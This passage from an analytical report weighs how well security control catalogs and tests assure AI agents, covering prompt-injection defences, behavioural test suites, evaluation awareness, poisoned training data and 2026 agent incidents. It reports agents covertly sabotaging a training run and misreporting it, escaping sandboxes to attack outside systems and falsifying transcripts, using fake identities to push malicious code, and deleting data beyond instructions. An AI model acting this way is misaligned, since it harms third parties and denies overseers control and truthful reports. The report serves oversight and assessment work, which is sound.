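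An office could test its own approvers with little effort. Over several months, it could mix 50 fake requests with known faults into the manager's queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many she refuses. If she refuses 40, she probably catches between two thirds and nine tenths of requests with faults of that kind. This estimate is rough, but it is much more informative than a policy stating that a human reviews all large payments.

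### Results a catalog could state as pass or fail

The rule for sorting the agencies' recommendations also works for the safeguards in these experiments. The table separates results an assessor can state in advance from those the assessor can only count.

| Safeguard | What could pass or fail | What an assessor can only count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on tools and payments | The monitor refuses every call outside the written rules | How often permitted calls are mistaken or fraudulent |
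| CaMeL's separation of planning from reading | The planner receives no untrusted text, the second model has no tools, and every call goes through the policy check | How often the second model returns a wrong value, and how many tasks the agent finishes |
| Rules written by a model, as in Progent | The software checks every call against the current rules | How often the rules are too loose or too strict |
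| Filter | The filter runs on every document before the agent reads it | How many attacks it misses, and how much useful material it blocks |
| Model trained to resist attacks | The office runs the version it tested | How often attacks succeed after one attempt, ten or a hundred |
| Human approval | No payment above the limit goes out without approval, and the approver sees the real payee and amount | How many bad requests the approver refuses |

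A catalog could turn any of the counts into a pass or fail by setting a threshold, but the result would depend on who ran the test. If the catalog had required an attack success rate below 20%, the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have passed on AgentDojo's existing attacks, with 11%, and failed on CAISI's new ones, with 81%. A usable requirement would have to specify the testers' skill, what they knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, and how soon to repeat the test. It would also have to set a minimum share of ordinary tasks completed, because an office could otherwise meet any threshold with an agent that never pays a claim.

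## Tests of how models behave

An expenses agent might delete a folder of old claims while tidying up, even if nobody has tried to mislead it. If its work requires permission to delete files, this could happen even when every access control passes. Developers and outside researchers now run many tests for this kind of behaviour, so a catalog could in principle require one and set a pass mark. The tests find real problems and large differences between agents, but their results depend so heavily on the exact set-up that a pass would provide much less assurance than a pass on AC-6 does.

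### Building a behavioural test

Testers need a scenario, repeated runs and a way to grade them. For the folder of old claims, they could copy the office's file system, with its new claims, temporary files and archive, and ask the agent to "clear out the junk". They would repeat this many times because the agent may act differently on each run. A short program would check whether the archive survived each time. To learn whether the agent sends misleading emails, they would need a person or another model to read the emails.

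Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used a model as the judge in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. It learns from old messages that it objected to a training run, that the project lead overruled it, and that the run will start at 22:00. Another AI agent simulates the rest of the company. Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models through this scenario 20 times each, and GPT-5.5 sorted the 240 transcripts into categories such as covert sabotage and compliance.

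Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of its 20 test runs, and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced a file that the training run needed with a file of zeros, then reported that training had finished with no errors. It disclosed the replacement only when the project lead asked directly about local changes. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the training run without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 test runs.

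Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking. They were searching for failures, and they refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have produced more failures in the other models. Twenty runs also leave a wide margin of error. If a model sabotages 11 of 20 runs, its true rate in that scenario could plausibly be from 34% to 74%, and a model that sabotages none could still have a rate of nearly 14%. The experiment shows that covert sabotage can happen and that one model does it repeatedly in this situation. An assessor would need a different kind of test to measure how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work.

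### Actions nobody asked for

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user makes a harmless request that the agent can fulfil without doing anything else. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files, and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

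Fixed rules graded about 7,500 runs by comparing the files before and after each run and checking the record of tool calls. A person regraded 50 of the runs and found that the rules had missed no violations, but that about a quarter of the runs they had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues tested several models inside four agent frameworks. A framework is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and decides when to ask the user. The table shows the share of runs with at least one unrequested action.

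| Framework | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 took unrequested actions 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. It had the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so a vendor's figure for a model may be a poor guide to how that model behaves in another company's framework. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other frameworks, which suggests that an agent can ask first without being less useful. That comparison somewhat favors OpenHands, because Qu and colleagues excluded its runs that timed out.

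Another suite might rank the same agents differently. *OverAct* (2026) measures needless access to private data through tool calls, which would include the expenses agent fetching an employee's entire payroll record to pay one taxi fare. Qu's suite would be a poor test for this because it has coding agents work on files.

Testers also come across misconduct while measuring something else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

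### Models that recognise tests

A clerk who knows that auditors are in the building may check receipts more carefully that week. Similarly, a model might behave better when its input looks like a test. It might also behave worse if it treats a simulation as having no consequences. In either case, the rate measured in the test would differ from the rate in the office.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and turned the answers into a score. When one test transcript and one real one were picked at random, the models gave the test the higher score between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest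 model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These figures measure how well a model can tell whether it is being tested when researchers ask it directly. They don't show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. Other evidence suggests that recent models consider it quite often. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of the runs of one pre-release evaluation.

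Anthropic has tried to measure whether such thoughts affect what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts from its behavioural audits, and a judge model scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how the choices changed. If the model became more careful in that 43%, the audit makes it look safer than it is, but the effect may not matter if the model only wrote tidier reports.

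In Lynch's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is far too small to indicate anything, and the comparison is crude because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. An assessor working from a catalog would need the same option, since neither "satisfied" nor "not satisfied" would have been an honest finding in that case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns more generally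 that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

### Small changes to the prompt or the training

Qu and colleagues found a different problem while building their suite. Their first prompts included a note listing what the user had authorised, and this note reduced how often agents took unrequested actions. They ran 76 scenarios with and without the note, keeping everything else identical. An agent running on GLM-4.6 in Claude Code took no unrequested actions with the note, but took them in 13 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when the note was removed.

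A careful test designer would include such a note so that everyone agrees on what counts as a violation. But the finance manager will probably type only "tidy up the claims folder", so she would learn little about her own agent from a clean result in a test that included the note.

The note's effect on the same agent fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the number of files and other features. Chance also affects the results, particularly in small suites. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 violated its limits in 5 of the 76 scenarios with one random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) and in 16 with another. Results were much steadier in the larger suite, where one agent's rates over three seeds were 11.4%, 12.4% and 12.8%.

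Details that should be irrelevant can also change a model's answers. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes tests in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, Claude's developer, but not to users who mentioned Google or OpenAI. A test suite would catch this bias only if its designers thought to vary the company's name.

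Further training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Earlier research found that training GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in other kinds of models and training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A model can learn to limit its misbehaviour to the narrow area of its training examples, but general misbehaviour fits those examples better and withstands small changes to the model more easily, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

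An office might want to train its agent further on 5,000 past claims, including some that clerks approved against policy. These results mean the office should retest more than the agent's handling of claims. A catalog could require this wider retesting under CM-4, the control on analysing changes. The results don't show that a few bad approvals would corrupt the agent, because the researchers used deliberately bad examples.

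### Training data that passes a safety screen

Developers screen training data for harmful content, and an assessor can examine the screening software, its settings and its records. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much assurance such screening gives. They asked Claude to produce training examples that would teach a small research model to misbehave but still get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

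The researchers deliberately favoured the attackers. An outsider would not usually have a copy of the monitor to practise on, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that data can pass the screen and still make a model behave worse, so a record of successful screening is weaker evidence than it seems. It doesn't measure how often harmful data gets through by accident. Anthropic can use the examples to improve the monitor, although a new monitor would need testing against new attempts.

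A screen that inspects each dataset separately can also miss harm that appears when datasets are mixed, even if nobody is trying to get past it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating in programming tasks. Each example began with a special prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before. The researchers then trained the model on a mixture of one-fifth cheating examples and four-fifths clean examples with an ordinary prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 16% with the special prompt but didn't change with an ordinary one.

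Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contains both a programming task and the special prompt, nothing in the data indicates which of the two goes with cheating, and training tends to link cheating to the task. On this account, clean examples of the same task break that link, so the model associates bad behaviour with the prompt instead.

An assessor could have tested the cheating examples alone and found almost no effect, then approved the clean examples because they contained no cheating. A behavioural test of the finished model would also have missed the change unless it included the special prompt. The study used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this happens in commercial training.

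### What audits, internal inspection and retesting add

Anthropic has tested whether auditors can find a model's bad objective when they know only that something may be wrong. In a blind exercise published in 2025, its researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from the programs that score models' answers during training, even where those programs had known flaws. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective by searching the training data, provoking odd behaviour and inspecting the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find the objective.

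This is the best evidence that an audit can reveal a model's disposition as well as its conduct on a list of tasks. But the teams knew they were looking for something planted, and one exercise with a single model is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Most offices that rent a model, like the fourth team, lack access to the weights and the training data. Anthropic has since released an open replication of the model that other teams can practise on.

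Auditors have been less successful at a related task. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment with 11 research codebases that contained deliberate sabotage. When the best AI auditor compared a sabotaged codebase with an honest one, it ranked the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, and people with AI assistance did slightly worse. That accuracy would help an assessor decide where to look first, but it is too low to justify issuing a certificate. The auditors searched code, which may be harder or easier than searching a model for an objective.

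Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that altering these activations can weaken the behaviour linked to recognising a test and make the model's output more like what it produces in real use. A developer could run a test suite with and without this alteration and compare the results, which would help produce the estimate that cheema wants. Soligo and colleagues also isolated an internal pattern that corresponds to general misalignment, and a developer could monitor for it. These methods detect patterns that researchers have already identified, and nobody knows what share of bad dispositions those patterns cover.

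Retesting after every update is simpler, and any office can do it. In Lynch's sabotage scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 intervened without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The drop from 13 to 2 is too large to be chance, although the smaller changes could be. A newer version can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Retesting catches such changes if the test suite covers them.

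There is also some evidence that a good score on a test suite reflects how a model behaves outside that suite. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Models trained with the best method also behaved better in longer audits, and the method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, Anthropic calls such audits "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

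### A behavioural control with a pass mark

NIST could, for example, add a control that requires an organisation to run its agent on test suite S before deployment and after every change, and to confirm that the agent takes unrequested actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. An assessor could check the records and repeat the test, which makes this control much better than an instruction to "ensure that the agent behaves appropriately".

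Few current agents would pass. If S were Qu's suite, all 15 combinations of model and framework in the study would fail, since even the best had a rate of 0.2%. A better agent would need about 3,000 clean runs to pass, by the rule of three. Running each of the 500 scenarios six times would not fully meet that requirement, because the repeats aren't independent.

At such a low threshold, grading errors could also change the result. Qu's fixed rules were good enough to detect a difference between 1% and 28%, but a few false alarms in 3,000 runs could make a satisfactory agent fail. Rechecking 50 runs can't show that the rules miss very few violations. A simple count also gives the same weight to deleting a temporary file as to deleting the only copy of the passwords.

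A pass could be misleading if an agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent takes unrequested actions in 0.05% of runs when it treats the situation as a test, and in 1% when it doesn't. If it recognises 95% of the suite's scenarios as tests, its measured rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1%, or just under 1 in 1,000. The agent passes, but its rate in the office, where it doesn't think it is being tested, is 1%, about ten times the measured rate.

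A pass would therefore certify one version of a model, in one framework, with particular instructions and tools, on suite S as graded that day. If the provider updates the model or the office adds a tool, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use. It would cover needless access to payroll records, misleading emails or covert sabotage only if S included scenarios for them. S would also become less useful once developers could train on it, so somebody would have to keep part of it secret and replace scenarios regularly.

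The control would probably work better without a universal pass mark. The catalog could require the office to run a suite of tests based on its own work, record the rate and the configuration, and explain any rise. With 300 runs before and after an update, the office would usually notice an increase from 1% to 5%, but not one from 0.1% to 0.5%. The comparison also assumes that the new version recognises tests about as often as the old one, which may not be true, judging by Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

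The office can act on a failure without knowing its exact rate. If the agent deletes archived claims in 4 of 300 runs, the finance manager can move the archive to storage that the agent's account can't change. An assessor can then check that restriction under AC-6 by trying to delete a claim with the agent's login.

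## What incidents with agents show

In the test where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, the agents had a live internet connection, and some of them used it against real people. Several similar incidents came to light in 2026. Like case reports in medicine, they can establish that something happens, and often how, but not how frequently. Each case can also show which ordinary control was in place, which one was missing or ignored, and which part of the problem no control addressed.

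### An agent that stayed in its sandbox

AISI ran the test in July 2026 to measure how well AI models can hack, giving each agent a challenge to solve on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs between them, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

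AISI ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that kept them isolated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. None needed to, because AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. AISI describes these choices as common practice in such tests, but admits that it didn't reconsider the internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

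Monitoring also helped, but only three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test itself, and such a monitor might have caught the activity sooner.

The reviewer who refused the code was outside AISI. An assessor checking AISI's controls could not have given AISI credit for that refusal, because AISI had no say in how the project reviewed contributions. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

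SP 800-53 already covers most of what was missing. Under SC-7(5), a system blocks network connections by default and allows only exceptions on a list. An assessor could test this from inside the sandbox by downloading an approved tool, which should succeed, and then trying to post a comment on a public website, which should fail. A list of approved sites would not be enough, because GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, both supplies software and accepts public contributions. The rule would have to allow downloads from GitHub and block posts to it.

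AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of the paused tests.

### Why the agents went beyond the task

Tighter network access would have protected the maintainer, but it would not have changed whatever led the agent to try deception. AISI's main explanation is that the agent kept searching for a way to complete a hard task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt contributed by leading the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

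AISI also says it never specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Willison (2026) found the incident "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Those conditions made it possible, but they don't explain the differences between models. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs of the same evaluation. If they had shared Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 30,000. The true odds are probably less extreme, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some of the five may have behaved better only because they were less capable.

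It is also unclear what the agent took to be real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is because of better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

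AISI warns that it observed a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In an October follow-up on the models' behaviour, AISI (2026) still concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### An alert that did not stop the test

OpenAI had a more damaging incident in the same month. Its agents were also taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had turned an internal service for installing software into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,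 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts about 1,200 agents on the main board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had previously known about, so an assessor who checked the isolation that spring might reasonably have passed it. OpenAI did, however, have several chances to notice that it was failing:

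- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
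- **8 July:** Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19 and 20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence that its own agents were involved.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

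An assessor could have passed OpenAI's monitoring on the evidence of 27 June, because the tool raised an alert and the people who investigated it correctly identified its source. The failure was in how they responded to that finding. Eight days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the July response still did not know about the message board that the June responders had identified. Control IR-4 in SP 800-53 covers incident handling, but an organisation can have a plan, a rota and trained staff and still wrongly decide that an alert can wait.

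OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "should have" in the summary it published the same day. The difference matters because an assessor can't easily call the June decision a failure unless a written rule required the staff to stop the run.

OpenAI has since written a stricter rule. When monitoring produces one of its most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. An assessor can test the rule under IR-3, the control on testing incident response, by sending a realistic false alert on a Saturday night and timing how long the activity continues.

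OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but did not use it in these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. Records also need protection from the agents they describe, since METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated.

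Impossible tasks probably contributed here too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An expenses agent could face a similar problem if the finance department told it to clear every claim by Friday and one claim needed a replacement receipt from a hotel that had closed. The department can make "refer to a person" an acceptable result for any claim and test whether the agent uses it. SP 800-53 doesn't seem to have a control that specifically requires checking whether a system can complete its task within its limits.

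The instructions and software around the model also made a large difference. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using the instructions and agent framework from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. That is a good reason to use them, but they make attacks rarer rather than impossible, so a company that runs tens of thousands of agents can't rely on them as a barrier.

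### A gym class and a deleted database

Incidents in ordinary use have mostly been smaller. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who was testing an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, a popular agent program. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent booked him into a gym class months earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. To find out, the agent removed the person in first place, and it couldn't undo this when Andrew asked.

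The gym's booking system apparently didn't check whether the person cancelling a place was the person who held it. AC-3, one of the most basic controls in the catalog, requires systems to enforce such permissions, and a tester with two ordinary accounts could have found the flaw in minutes. Andrew couldn't have fixed the gym's software, but he could have required the agent to ask before it changed anything that belonged to someone else. TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent later drafted an email to warn the software's provider about the flaw, and that it did wait for his approval before sending it.

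The Australian Signals Directorate responded the day after the ABC's report with a note (ASD, 2026) that classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. Such a review would probably have prevented the stranger from losing their place, provided Andrew had read the request properly.

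In a more damaging case in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had repeatedly told it to make no further changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction, and the agent's account still had permission to alter the live database. CM-5, the control on who may make changes, would have required the account's permissions to enforce the ban as well. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. An assessor can verify this by trying to delete a live record with the agent's login. The ability to recover data limited the damage, as it would have after a human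 mistake. However, no permission would have prevented the agent's false statement about recovery, and a less persistent user might have believed it and given up.

### Access wider than the task, and access rules defeated

In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) divides such incidents into two kinds. In an "authority failure", an agent has wider access than its task requires and uses it to do things outside the task, as in AISI's test. In a "containment failure", it defeats the controls that restrict its access, as in OpenAI's. The table applies both descriptions to each case because some incidents involve both.

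Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its partners. According to Anthropic, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Bhushan notes that Claude then gained unauthorised access to real systems.

| Case | Was access wider than the task? | Did the agent defeat access rules? | A test that could have exposed the weakness |
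|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | Yes: open internet access | Not those of AISI's sandbox, though it broke GitHub's terms of service | Try to post on a public website from inside the sandbox |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes: an internet connection that was open by mistake | Yes, at outside organisations | Try to open a public web page from inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, at first: a shared login with which agents could leave files for one another | Yes, at OpenAI and at Hugging Face | Have a capable agent attack the sandbox, and send a false alert to the responders |
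| Gym booking | Yes: the system let the agent cancel a stranger's place | Partly: it got round the limit on early booking | Try to cancel another member's place from an ordinary account |
| Replit database | Yes: permission to delete live data | No, it broke only an instruction | Try to delete a live test record with the agent's login |

In every case, including OpenAI's, the agents had more access than their task required. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a login the company had given them, and OpenAI found that this step exploited no flaw. They later bypassed access rules, partly by using information they had shared on the board. A narrower login might not have stopped them, since they rebuilt the board by another method in July, but it would have removed the easiest starting point.

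These cases are fairly encouraging for control catalogs, because four of the five involved a weakness that a competent assessor could have found with one simple test, using controls written long before agents existed. OpenAI's sandbox is the exception. A checklist can confirm that a barrier exists and resists known attacks, but it provides much less assurance against an agent that can discover new ones. OpenAI concludes that organisations should never assume any single control is fully robust, and should use several independent ones. In OpenAI's case, the alarm sounded two weeks before the break-in, so those controls have to include people who are ready to stop the agent.

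Bhushan thinks narrower permissions are still not enough. Like Patil, he wants every action to be traceable to the person who authorised it, with authority shrinking each time one agent passes work to another. Even if this had worked perfectly in AISI's test, it would have allowed the connection, because AISI had authorised its agents to use the internet. To block it, AISI would also have had to specify that the agents could only download tools.

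### What five cases can't establish

The published cases probably overrepresent spectacular failures, and organisations that investigate carefully and admit what they find. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish theirs, and Andrew and Lemkin told their own stories. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A company whose agent overpaid a supplier might never notice, and would have little reason to announce it if it did. Outside investigations can also have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR examined and could remove non-public information from METR's findings, although METR writes that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

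The test settings were also unusual. AISI and OpenAI gave capable models hacking tasks, some of them impossible or seemingly so, and switched off filters that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and found that those agents were more likely to join the message board. An expenses agent works under very different conditions. The gym and Replit cases are closer to office work, but both agents worked for enthusiasts who were trying out the technology.

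Above all, nobody has counted the uneventful uses. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is a rate, but only for one hacking test. Anthropic came closest to a wider count when it searched its records for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Four in 9.2 million is not an accident rate for agents, because many of the flagged transcripts may have involved no real connection, the search didn't count milder incidents, and Claude may have missed some. There isn't even a rough figure for agents in ordinary use. TNW points out that mishaps attract far more attention than everyday use, and that most people have never used an agent.

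## What audits and certificates show

Ordinary software has a much longer record than agents do, so researchers can compare organisations that follow recommended controls with organisations that don't. Most of the evidence suggests that the controls help, though how much is uncertain. These results are a fair benchmark for agents, because it would be unfair to fault a catalog for protecting an expenses agent no better than it protects a payroll department.

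### Whether certified organisations have fewer breaches

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate that covers five basic technical areas, including firewalls, user access and prompt security updates. An organisation assesses itself, and a certification body reviews the answers. For the Plus version, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites insurance data from 2022 showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. On the day the evaluation came out, the responsible minister, Clark, put the difference at 92% in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said the government could now prove the scheme works. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the 92% figure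 comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate.

Neither figure proves that the certificate prevents attacks, because organisations that seek one may be more careful to begin with. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, that careful organisations make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%, and that 90% of certified organisations are careful, compared with 20% of the others. Certified organisations would then claim in 1.4% of years and the others in 4.2%, so the certified rate would be 67% lower. A 92% difference is harder to explain this way, because careless organisations would have to claim more than 12 times as often as careful ones.

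The evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. DSIT acknowledges that holders may be more security-minded than other organisations. But many did not seek certification voluntarily, since 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. The evaluation did not try to measure the effect on successful attacks, which are infrequent and which victims may not report.

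*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is a better attempt to separate cause from selection. It used a compulsory Israeli government survey that asked firms which of 20 controls they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past year. In the raw data, firms with more controls reported more attacks, probably because attractive targets invest more in security and firms often add controls after an attack. Gandal and Moore (2026) later found that attacked firms went on to adopt more of NIST's security functions than other firms did.

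To get round this problem, Gandal and colleagues compared 993 firms that knew of guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in 2017, well before the attacks in the survey. The 384 firms that had fully implemented it had 15.8 controls on average, and 42% of them had to handle an attack. The other 609 had 14.7 controls, and 49% had to handle one. Dividing the 7-point difference in attack rates by the difference of 1.1 controls gives an effect of roughly 6 percentage points per control. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. In the full analysis, the researchers also adjust for size, industry and online activity. They estimate that, for the riskiest large firms, adopting six basic controls, such as two-factor login and up-to-date software, cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

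The method assumes that following the guidance reduced attacks only by leading firms to use more controls. But a firm that works through more than 140 pages of government advice may also have more attentive staff, and the estimate would wrongly count the staff's effect as an effect of the controls. The firms also reported their own controls without an assessor checking them, and the survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

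The quality of the assessment seems to matter too. When accountants audit a listed American company, they test the controls on computer systems that affect its financial reports, and a public board inspects the accountants' work. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, used those inspections to identify auditors with weaknesses in this testing. When these auditors improved their testing, their clients became significantly less likely to have a data breach. An assessor may therefore protect the expenses office better by attempting a forbidden payment than by reading its policy.

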